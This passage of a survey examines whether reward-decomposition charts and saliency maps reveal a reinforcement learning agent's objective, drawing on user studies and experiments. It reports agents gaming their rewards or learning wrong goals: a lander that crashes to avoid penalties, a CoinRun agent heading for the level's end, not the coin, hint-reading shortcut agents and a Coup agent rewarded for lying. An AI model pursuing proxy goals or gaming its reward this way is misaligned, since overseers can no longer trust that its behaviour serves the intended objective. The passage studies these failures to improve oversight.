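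Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. Positive entries are reasons for the chosen action, and negative entries are reasons against it.

With ten or more components, this column becomes hard to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. Let $d$ be the total size of the negative differences. The explanation first takes the smallest set of positive differences that add up to more than $d$. For the robot, $d = 2 + 1.71 = 3.71$, and the parcel's 8.1 exceeds this by itself.

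The second half of the explanation shows why all the chosen positive reasons are needed. Let $v$ be the sum of those reasons, excluding the smallest. The explanation adds the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size is greater than $v$. The robot has only one positive reason, so $v = 0$ and any single negative reason is enough. The rule selects the larger one, which is the charger. The full explanation is therefore that the robot turns right for the parcel at the expense of the charger, and it leaves out energy. If the chosen action is better on every component, both sets are empty.

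### Which future does each component assume?

Reward decomposition is older than its use in explanation. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a version proposed by Russell and Zimdars in 2003, in which several sub-agents each learn from their own reward function and pass their Q-values to an aggregator. The aim was faster learning, since each sub-agent may need only part of the input. Van Seijen and colleagues pursued the same aim in 2017 with the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), a neural network with a separate output for each reward component. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to explanation. Its example is a game in which the agent has one Q-function for each kind of fruit it can collect and another for the penalty of being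 hit by lightning.

A method that learns good behavior quickly may still produce misleading bars. The difficulty is that $Q_c$ includes future rewards, and the learning rule has to assume something about what the agent will do next. HRA updates each component toward

$r_c + \gamma \max_b Q_c(s',b)$

This assumes that from the next state on, the agent will do whatever is best for component $c$ alone. For example, if the robot is one step before the junction and we ignore energy, the parcel component's value is calculated as if the robot will turn right, and the charger component's as if it will turn left. HRA therefore values the step into the junction at $0.9 \times (8.1 + 2) = 9.09$. The robot can't do both, so the correct value is $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$.

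Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an HRA agent in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold bars, cliffs and a treasure that ends the run. The agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then walked into the wall beside it until time ran out. A bar chart of each reward component's value for each move showed why. The treasure component had about the same value for every move, since the agent could always fetch the treasure later. Every move except taking the treasure also had a large value for gold, because the gold values were computed as if the agent would go and get the gold next. Walking into the wall left both the treasure and the gold available, so the agent had the same values at the next step and made the same move again.

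Their own rule, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action $a^+$ that is best in the next state for the sum of all components, and updates every component toward

$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+)$

All the components are now based on the same future behavior. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the agent stores its estimates in a table and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the neural version came very close to the true values in Cliffworld.

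A third rule, decomposed SARSA, updates toward the value of the action the agent actually takes next. During training, some of those actions are random so that the agent explores. The components therefore estimate future rewards for an agent that still makes random moves, which developers normally switch off when training ends.

### What developers found in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues wrote their explanation tool mainly for people who build agents. Their second test was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated rocket has to land on a pad. They separated the reward into a crash penalty, a landing bonus, two fuel costs and four shaping rewards for keeping level, touching the ground with the legs, moving slowly and being close to the pad. Agents trained with the two rules other than HRA learned to land safely.

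To the researchers' surprise, the shaping rewards governed nearly all of these agents' decisions. In one typical state near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine contained only the speed and distance rewards, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. Potential-based shaping, the safe kind, would have added the same amount to every action's value in a given state, so it could not have explained a preference for one action over another. Juozapaitis and colleagues treat the result as a warning to the designer, who wants the rocket to land but has trained an agent that chooses its actions mostly on the basis of shaping rewards.

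Each bar in the difference chart compares two actions, assuming the agent takes one of them once and then flies normally. A competent agent can skip one burst of the engine and still land, so the expected crash penalty is nearly the same either way and its bar is close to zero. Even an agent organised entirely around not crashing could have the same chart. The small bar is good evidence that the crash penalty was not why the agent fired the engine this time, but weak evidence about whether avoiding crashes matters to its behavior as a whole.

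The HRA agent in the same game preferred to crash. Its bars showed that it left the engines off to avoid the penalties for fuel, speed and instability, and ended the flight early to save points. Some of its bars also showed large positive values for components that can only be penalties, which is impossible. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the standard algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, which had pushed some estimates slightly above zero early in training. The learning rule then compounded those errors. This mistake would probably have gone unnoticed in an undivided Q-value.

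### The Oregon State study

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the bars help people who know nothing about AI. The test used a simple strategy game. The agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and must attack something in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its allies. The reward had six components: damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The agent trained for 30,000 games with decomposed SARSA.

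The 124 participants, none of whom studied computer science, came to a laboratory at Oregon State University for two hours. The researchers divided them into four groups. One saw the reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game. At each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted what the agent would attack and then saw its choice, with any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored against a list of correct points.

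Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, participants who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than those who saw no bars (p = 0.012). The same pooling for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). So the bars probably helped, but the experiment does not show that they are enough on their own.

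Participants' answers were scored on four main points, one of which was that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the 46 participants who wrote this, 36 had seen the reward bars. This is weaker evidence for the bars than it looks, because the tutorial had introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score. The scoring also assumed that the agent's objective was its training reward.

Participants' predictions were erratic in every group and did not improve over the session. When the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of one threatening an ally, 77% of participants guessed wrong, and most of those who guessed right had seen the bars. Another decision depended mainly on the value the agent placed on its own health, and everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong. At three of the 14 decisions, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst.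 Some people in the group with both explanations complained that they had too much to consider, and participants in that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) looked back on the experiment and concluded that reward-decomposition bars had helped people predict the agent's moves more than saliency maps had, but that no explanation suited every person and situation.

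### The penalty that never came

The study's most informative finding came from a flaw in the agent that Anderson and colleagues called "paranoia". The agent's reward bars often showed a large expected penalty for harming friendly units, even for attacks on enemies. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit unless it had no alternative.

They traced it to SARSA. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random, and some of those attacks hit friends. It learned to include these accidents in its forecasts, and the forecasts stayed in the network after the random moves had stopped. For example, if the agent chooses randomly on 10% of turns, one of the four quadrants holds a friend, and hitting it loses 100 points, the expected loss is $0.1 \times 0.25 \times 100 = 2.5$ points per turn. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, an agent that expects to survive indefinitely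 forecasts a loss of $2.5 \times (0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 22.5$ points after the current turn, although the real loss is zero once exploration ends.

Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out the problem, and all eight had seen the bars. One wrote that the AI seemed "afraid of what might happen" on a future map full of friendly forts. This was a modest success for the method. Nobody could have found the false forecast by watching the agent, which behaved well, but a large majority of the people who saw the bars did not mention the problem.

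It's less clear what can be learned about the agent's objective from the penalty. If the penalty were the same for all four quadrants, it would not affect the choice. In the example, however, an action that gets the tank destroyed at once avoids the 22.5-point loss, so a false forecast could make dying early look attractive. The participant with the highest score described the agent this way, saying that it gave a positive value to its own destruction for the sake of its allies and attacked the largest base to take the most damage.

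The description sounds like self-sacrifice. A more mundane explanation is that the agent added up six numbers, one of which was wrong. Both explanations predict the same attacks in this game, and the bars support both.

### Highway and Pacman

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities. For each pair of reward components, they asked participants which one the agent valued more, or whether it was indifferent. Only some participants saw reward bars. The researchers also varied how they chose the moments of play to show, using either HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out decisive states, or random sampling.

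In the first environment, the agent drove on a highway and earned points for speeding up, changing lanes and being in the rightmost lane. For example, an agent called Fast and Furious earned 8, 5 and 1 points for these, while the Good Citizen earned 1, 3 and 8. The second environment was the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with reward components for normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts (which Ms. Pac-Man can eat briefly after eating a power pill) and dying. The researchers recruited 164 people for each study through Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after screening, kept 127 for the highway study and 159 for the Ms. Pac-Man study.

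In both environments, each group with bars answered significantly better than each group without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 in Highway and below 0.001 in Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. Participants who did better thanks to the bars were not noticeably more confident or satisfied.

Participants still had difficulty when an agent's preferences were close. When asked whether Fast and Furious preferred speeding up to changing lanes, 55% of those who saw bars with HIGHLIGHTS answered correctly, as did 44% of those who saw bars with random states. Without bars, the figures were 26% and 18%, both below the one in three expected from guessing among the three answers.

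Participants without bars watched short videos, while those with bars saw still images. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, though the lack of video seems more likely to have hurt the bar groups than helped them.

The Pacman agents are the more interesting case, because their priorities did not follow the prices. Multiplying the basic rewards by the weights that Septon and colleagues used for each agent gives the following rewards:

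| Agent | Normal pill | Power pill | Blue ghosts | Dying | Priorities, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 to 160 | −10 | normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 to 1.6 | −0.1 | power pills, then the other two equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 to 1,600 | −0.1 | ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

The first agent was trained on the basic rewards, which suggest that it would chase ghosts. The reward decomposition bars showed that its order of priorities was the exact reverse of what those rewards suggest. Septon and colleagues explain that the maze contains a huge number of normal pills and few of anything else, so the agent focused on the pills even though each one earned the smallest reward.

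Septon and colleagues determined the priorities in the last column by watching each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games. The correct answers came partly from the same numbers that the bars display, so participants who read the tallest bar had a good chance of answering correctly. The researchers suggest that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task.

A tall bar may also mean either that the component decides what the agent does or that the agent will collect a lot of that reward whatever it does. Suppose Pacman expects 60 points from normal pills whether it turns left or right, and 5 points from a power pill only if it turns left. The power pill determines the turn, even though the normal-pill bar is twelve times as tall as the power-pill bar. Bars for both actions would show this, but participants in the Pacman study saw only the bars for the chosen action,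 because several of the joystick moves are redundant. They could safely conclude from such a chart that the agent gets most of its points from normal pills, but not that it would give up a power pill for a normal pill.

### Air combat and air traffic

The method has since moved into military and safety-critical simulations, where the operator has much the same need as the test operator in DARPA's call for proposals. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2023), sponsored by the arms company BAE Systems, groups the reward components of a simulated fighter pilot by meaning and presents two cases in which the result could help people debug the agent. The follow-up, *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024), applies decomposition across many tactical situations and reports that it reveals an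 agent's strategic preferences and the strengths and weaknesses of its tactics.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with saliency maps and trajectory analysis to track how the agent's priorities shift and whether it respects safety constraints. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each reward component further, by when the agent expects to receive it.

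A pattern across many situations is better evidence of an agent's priorities than a single chart. But it is still a pattern in forecasts of the training reward, and it covers only the situations that the developers chose to simulate.

### Do the bars show what the agent intends?

Septon and colleagues write that reward decomposition "reflects the intentions of an agent". They also write that its values reflect the agent's true decision-making policy because the agent learns them during training. The second claim is much easier to defend than the first.

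One problem with the first is that the designer chooses the names. A designer could record 9 of the parcel's 10 points under "end of corridor" and 1 under "parcel". The total reward in every state, the correct total Q-values and the best policy would stay the same, but the bars for turning right would change from 8.1 for the parcel to 7.29 for the end of the corridor and 0.81 for the parcel. More generally, a designer can add any amount to one component and subtract it from another without changing the sum, and no fact about the agent makes one of the resulting charts the correct one.

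Automating the split does not remove the problem. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's Python code so that it returns several components, each with a short name. This saves work, but somebody still has to supply the reward function, and the names now depend on the language model's interpretation of the code. In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) propose a method for finding components from experience. They observe that earlier methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or lost performance without it. Even a perfect method of this type would split up the training reward, and a person would have to name the components.

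The chart has no bar for a goal that is not a component of the training reward. Langosco and colleagues' agent hoarded keys, although it had been rewarded only for opening chests. If they had decomposed its reward, a detour to collect a useless key could have appeared only as expected reward from chests. In Septon and colleagues' Highway study, the network had outputs only for the three kinds of positive reward. The chart therefore had no bar for the crash penalty, and viewers could not learn from it how much the driver's choices depended on avoiding crashes.

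Even a bar correctly named after the reward the agent received in training may track something else, because its height depends on whatever features the network learned to associate with that reward. A designer would naturally call CoinRun's only reward component "coin", but the critic had learned to value the end wall, so that bar would have been tall there even with no coin in view.

*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives a language model access to the decomposed values so that it can explain a robot's behavior. The paper suggests that examining the parts of the reward may remove the ambiguity in what an agent does. This is often reasonable for a single past choice, since the values can show, for example, whether a robot turned because of the reward for a parcel or the reward for a charger, but not whether it would still go to the parcel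 if the parcel were somewhere new.

The claim about the true decision policy holds up better. An agent that picks the action with the highest sum adds up the quantities shown in the bars, so they are part of its decision rule. This is an advantage over a chart computed afterwards from a separate model, but it does not guarantee that the bars are accurate forecasts. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, where each component is based on a different future, and Anderson and colleagues used SARSA, where the components are based on a future with random moves. Both main user studies therefore showed people numbers that the agent used to choose actions but that did not correctly describe the rewards the agent would receive.

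Wrong forecasts are useful to a developer who checks them. A bar labelled "coin" shows the predicted coin reward, and an experimenter can test it by moving the coin, letting the agent play on and counting the coin reward it collects. If the bar stays high but the reward doesn't come, the network has learned to value something else. An undivided Q-value can be tested the same way, but when it combines several components, an error in one can be masked by another.

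### Changing the weights after training

A stronger test is to change a component and see whether the behavior changes. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, did this with the card game Coup, in which players often claim to hold cards that they don't have. They gave the agent 10 points for winning, and a reward of 1 each for getting away with a lie, catching an opponent's lie and tempting an opponent into a false accusation. The agent chose actions by a weighted sum of the four components:

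$\sum_c m_c\, Q_c(s,a)$

Ordinary reward decomposition sets every weight $m_c$ to 1. Keane and colleagues trained one agent with a weight of 1 for winning and 0 for everything else. The agent still learned to forecast the reward for lying, but the forecast had no effect on its choices. A bar chart of the four components would have included a bar for lying anyway.

After training, they changed only the weight on lying and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies, and it won less often. With negative weights, lying fell almost to zero and the win rate barely changed. This is direct evidence, which no survey of viewers could provide, that the components can control what an agent does.

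The experiment also shows how a component differs from a goal. With a weight of 0 on lying, the agent still lied when this helped it win, so the value of those lies was part of its winning component. An operator could not have told from the size of the winning bar whether the agent would deceive opponents. Changing the weights also makes the forecasts out of date, because the network learned to predict what happens when the agent keeps playing only to win.

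Keane and colleagues note that their method works for agents that choose actions by Q-value, and that it is unclear how to extend it to agents that learn a policy directly. A developer could draw the same bars for an actor-critic agent's critic, but reweighting them after training would not change the agent's actions.

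## Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input, usually a frame of a video game, colored to show which regions most affect the network's output. The output can be the policy itself, so the method works on the actor of an actor-critic agent as well as on the critic. Saliency maps avoid two limits of reward bars, which require a training reward that splits into parts and explain a choice only if the agent acts on its Q-values.

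A saliency map may highlight an enemy, but whether this is evidence that the agent is pursuing it depends on what the program measured to make the map.

### Four ways to compute a map

A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, shows, for each pixel, how fast an output, such as the network's score for "move left", would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. Making one takes little compute, but *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) found that the maps of game-playing agents were generally poor. The paper points out that the change a gradient picks out may have no physical meaning, because it tends to lead away from any image the game could produce.

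Their own method, a perturbation map, blurs one small region of the frame and measures how much the output changes. The blurred frame is

$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 around the chosen point and falls toward 0 farther away, so only the area around that point becomes blurry. In Pong, blurring the ball makes its position less certain. Painting a gray square over it would also add new edges and a new color.

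The saliency of the chosen point is then

$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$

where $\pi_u(I)$ is the list of raw scores that the network gives the actions before it converts them to probabilities. For the critic, the formula uses the two value estimates instead. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the calculation at every fifth pixel across and down an 80-by-80 frame, which takes about 256 runs of the network, and color the actor's map blue and the critic's red.

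Suppose a network scores "left" at 2 and "right" at 0, and blurring the ball changes both scores to 1. The ball's saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$. Now suppose that blurring a corner of the screen raises both original scores by 2, to 4 and 2. The corner's saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2^2 + 2^2) = 4$, so it appears brighter than the ball on the map. But the corner has no influence on the agent's move, because the action probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is still 2.

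Object maps score whole objects. In the version Iyer and colleagues published in 2018, a program finds known objects by comparing the frame with stored templates, paints over each one with the background color, and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. This gives one number per object, which can be positive or negative, unlike the squared difference above.

An attention map comes from a module that the designer builds into the network before training. The module gives each region of the image a weight that controls how much of that region's information reaches the later layers, and the map displays these weights. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) takes this approach with its agent RS-Rainbow, and contrasts it with perturbation maps, which need hundreds of network runs for a single frame. The method can't explain an agent trained without the module. A heavily weighted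 region may also have little effect on the action, since later layers can ignore it.

### Isolating what matters to one move

A chess program might value a position highly because it still has its queen, even when the queen is irrelevant to its next move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses such a position to criticize the earlier methods. In this position, Stockfish, a strong chess program, traps two black pieces with a bishop move. Removing white's queen changes the value of every move, so both perturbation and object maps highlight it. The perturbation map also highlights a certain black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move better.

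Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one piece at a time and scores its importance to the chosen move $\hat a$. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$P(s,\hat a) = \dfrac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$

where $s'$ is the position without the piece. If removing the piece lowers every Q-value equally, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is 0. This takes care of the queen.

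To deal with the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen move and computes the shares of the remaining moves, before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is large if the removal has reshuffled them. The final score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity measure $K$:

$K = \dfrac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \dfrac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$

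For example, let the chosen move have a Q-value of 2 and two alternatives have values of 1 and 0.

| Piece removed | Q-values afterwards | Fall in chosen move's Q-value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

An object map would rate the queen and the knight equally, but SARFA separates them completely. It only partly discounts the pawn, which may be useful because the pawn is the reason the third move isn't better. Someone asking why the agent chose one move over another needs to know about the pawn, though someone asking only why it chose that move may not care.

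Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-strength players. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with SARFA's maps, 41% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with object maps. Players therefore did worse with either of the last two kinds of map than with none, although the paper's text describes object maps as marginally better than none. The study is good evidence that SARFA picks out the pieces that make a move work. It is no evidence that saliency maps can reveal an agent's objective, because Stockfish was already known to be playing to win.

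*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a wider group of methods, those that look for the features that reproduce the network's chosen action, explain a neural network more than a reinforcement learning agent. An image classifier also turns pixels into an output, and the calculation these methods use does not include what happens after the action.

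### An agent that read the answers off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can show when an agent does well for the wrong reason. They encoded an expert agent's preferred action for each frame in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, then trained a new agent to predict the expert's actions. A control agent had the same training, but its hint pixels were random, so it had to use the game itself. They ran the experiment in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders and stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline.

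The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. But in all three games, the saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them.

They then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. Each student watched videos of both Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students chose the control agent, 15 chose the agent that relied on hints, and 5 could not tell. With maps, the numbers were 18, 8 and 5. After seeing the maps, 21 of the 31 said that the agent that relied on hints mainly used the hint pixels to make its decisions.

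The maps probably caused this shift, but the study design makes the size of their effect uncertain. All participants saw the maps after they had already watched the plain videos of both agents, and no group watched the plain videos twice for comparison. Even with the maps highlighting the cue at the top of the screen, 13 of the 31 participants did not pick the right agent. The test was also easy because the researchers had planted the cue and knew where it should appear in the maps.

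Finding a planted cue is useful because it predicts that the agent will fail when the cue disappears. But it only shows what the agent uses to choose its actions, not the goal those actions bring about. Suppose one expert is trained to collect coins and another to avoid them, and two agents learn to copy them by reading hints, one agent per expert. Both agents' saliency maps would highlight the hint pixels in the same way, even though one agent collects coins and the other avoids them.

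The hint-reading agents are also an odd test case for objectives because they were trained only to match an expert and did not learn from reward.

### Seeking, avoiding and steering by

The same ambiguity affects ordinary objects. Imagine three delivery robots that all turn right at a junction. The first turns toward a parcel on the right, the second turns away from a pit on the left, and the third has learned to turn right whenever it sees a certain poster. Each robot scores "right" at 2 and "left" at 0, and blurring the parcel, pit or poster changes both scores to 1, so all three objects have a saliency of 1.

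Keeping the sign of the change in Q-value helps only a little. In an object map, removing the parcel would lower the Q-value of turning right. If the poster had always hung near a parcel during training, removing the poster could lower it too. A drop means that the network expects more reward when the object is present, which can happen whether the agent wants the object or the object only indicates that reward is near.

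An object can also be central to an agent's success and hardly show up in its saliency map, so someone who looks for the agent's goal only among the bright regions can miss that object. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up that shot, its map highlighted almost nothing except its own paddle, and the ball was barely salient. The researchers explain that the ball and the opponent move predictably, so the agent didn't need to keep checking them, and conclude that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

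An agent's goal may not correspond to anything in the image. If a policy has only learned to move right, as Langosco and colleagues concluded about their CoinRun agent, there is no goal object for a saliency map to highlight.

### What happened when the bricks moved

Researchers often read more into saliency maps than the maps show. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behavior. Only 3 had further experimental support, one from saliency maps of extra runs of the game and two from changes to the input, such as adding an object.

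Some of the claims were also hard to test even in principle. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues question whether any observation could show this to be false.

They then tested three claims of their own, which they had formed by watching saliency maps over several episodes and noting popular, interesting or unusual behavior. Their agents played versions of Atari games in which an experimenter can change the underlying state of the game. Unlike blurring part of a frame, this produces frames that the game itself could have rendered.

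The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it destroys many bricks in a row. The tunnel lights up on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If that were right, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways.

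The tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle to the other side as well did not restore the original pattern. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its position, so the first map was not evidence that the agent generally aims at tunnels. The experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went, so it does not show how well the agent would have exploited a tunnel somewhere else.

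The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's character. This could mean that points are part of the agent's objective, or that the agent uses the score to track its progress through the game. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same route will see the same scores at the same places and can use them to choose its next move.

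Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed number. They froze it, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random values, and ran 50 samples of 1,000 steps. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, and the loss depended on the type of change. This confirmed that the display affects the agent, as the saliency map had indicated. But the display's saliency over time stayed much the same whichever change they made, so the maps alone could not have shown which agent was about to play badly. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one correlation was statistically significant.

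The last claim was that the agent spots nearby enemies and avoids them, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, this pattern mostly did not hold. One of the five enemies did become somewhat more salient at close range (a correlation of −0.28 with distance), while another became slightly less so. When the researchers moved the enemies on purpose, no correlation was larger than 0.07 in either direction. The agent may still have been avoiding enemies, but the maps were not evidence of it.

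### Good news about the coin

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an actor-critic agent on the ordinary CoinRun game for about 2 billion steps. The only reward came from the coin, which was always at the end of the level, so the critic's estimate was roughly the probability that the agent would finish.

Instead of individual pixels, they examined a hidden layer in the middle of the network. Let $a$ be the layer's activity and $F$ the part of the network that turns this activity into the critic's estimate. They divided the estimate among the parts of the layer with a method called integrated gradients:

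$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$

This method gradually raises the layer's activity from zero and adds up each part's contribution along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate when the layer's activity is zero. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the parts into a few features, many of which responded to one type of object, such as coins, enemies or buzzsaws. Coins usually made positive contributions, meaning "good news" about finishing the level, while enemies and buzzsaws usually made negative ones, meaning "bad news".

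Some of this revealed errors that watching the agent could not. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

The researchers also tested their interpretation by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a colored picture, because it shows that the feature affects what the agent does. However, the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the unedited agent lost even more levels to them (32.2%) when the researchers made them invisible.

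In the levels examined, the attribution could not have shown which goal the agent would follow once the coin moved. A coin at the end of a level raises the estimate of an agent that wants the coin, and also of one that wants to reach the end and has learned that a coin means the end is near. Hilton and colleagues describe the underlying problem themselves. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both networks give the same estimates when the coin and wall appear together, but for a coin on its own the first would add 1 point and the second 3.

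Researchers later ran the published network in a slightly different version of the game with the coin moved. Unless the agent happened to run into the coin, it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Good news" correctly described the critic's response to coins in the original levels, but it was a poor predictor of where the agent would go.

Hilton and colleagues removed the features for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left. Removing the coin feature might have come closer to showing whether the coin was guiding the agent. If the agent had still finished its levels as before, they would have had reason to suspect that it was not. The incomplete result for buzzsaws suggests that even this test would have needed care.

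The study also shows that an agent with interpretable features can still have the wrong goal. Hilton and colleagues found that features became much easier to interpret when agents trained on more levels. Agents trained on 100 levels finished only about 63% of new levels, and many of their features made little sense. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished about 99%, and most of their features were interpretable. But the coin was at the end of every level, so even the more varied training did not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level.

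### From picture to experiment

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for exploring what an agent might be doing, provided that someone then tests the idea. They suggest that each claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behavior should result. For example, a test could disprove the claim that "the agent has learned to recognize a half-built tunnel and steers the ball toward it", unlike the claim that "the agent focuses on the tunnel".

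This defense seems fair, since an experimenter can't move every object in a game and a map suggests where to start. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from their maps that several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were not tracking the ghosts. They checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost had a reward of zero, so nothing directly taught the agents to stay away. The maps led them to this gap in the training signal, though they did not identify anyone's goal. A map can also miss the feature that matters, as with the Pong ball, so a dark region is a weak reason to skip a test.

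More recent work tries to make the first step depend less on a researcher's visual judgment. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to an object and average the total over 50 fixed frames. They repeat this throughout training and compare agents that differ in one respect, such as the learning algorithm or the reward. Because the frames stay the same, a change in the average must come from the network, not from the object's size or bright color. They also repeat the main results with other saliency methods and measure the agent's behavior, since they accept that saliency alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature.

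In a custom version of Pong, changing the reward altered both the agent's attention and its strategy, and the method reportedly exposed unintended strategies that the reward had encouraged. This comparison links saliency to objectives better than a single map does, but it starts from a known reward. Inferring an unknown objective from a pattern of attention is harder, because several objectives may produce the same pattern.

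A more basic problem is that a map may not describe the network at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of models that read breast scans, reviews the checks developed for image classifiers. One is to change the network's learned weights and see whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that some methods produce maps that are insensitive to the weights, so those maps cannot explain what the network learned. Another check is to delete the most salient regions, retrain the network and see how much worse it performs. On this check, several methods did little better than choosing regions at random.

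The results of these checks depend on how large the deleted patches are and what replaces them. A network may react to a gray patch because it is strange, not because of what is missing. A map that passes every check, as the parcel, pit and poster maps would, faithfully shows what the output responds to in that frame.

### Shapley values

The formulas so far change one region at a time, which can mislead when two regions carry the same information. If an agent can see the same warning in two places, blurring only one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Shapley values, from game theory, are calculated from every combination of regions, which avoids this problem. They divide a result among the members of a group according to how much each member adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join. In a parliament where two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two parties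 can form a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) applies Shapley values to what an agent observes. The paper points out that earlier uses of the method often left it unclear what was being divided, and it distinguishes three quantities: the probability of an action, the return the agent actually gets, and a prediction of that return.

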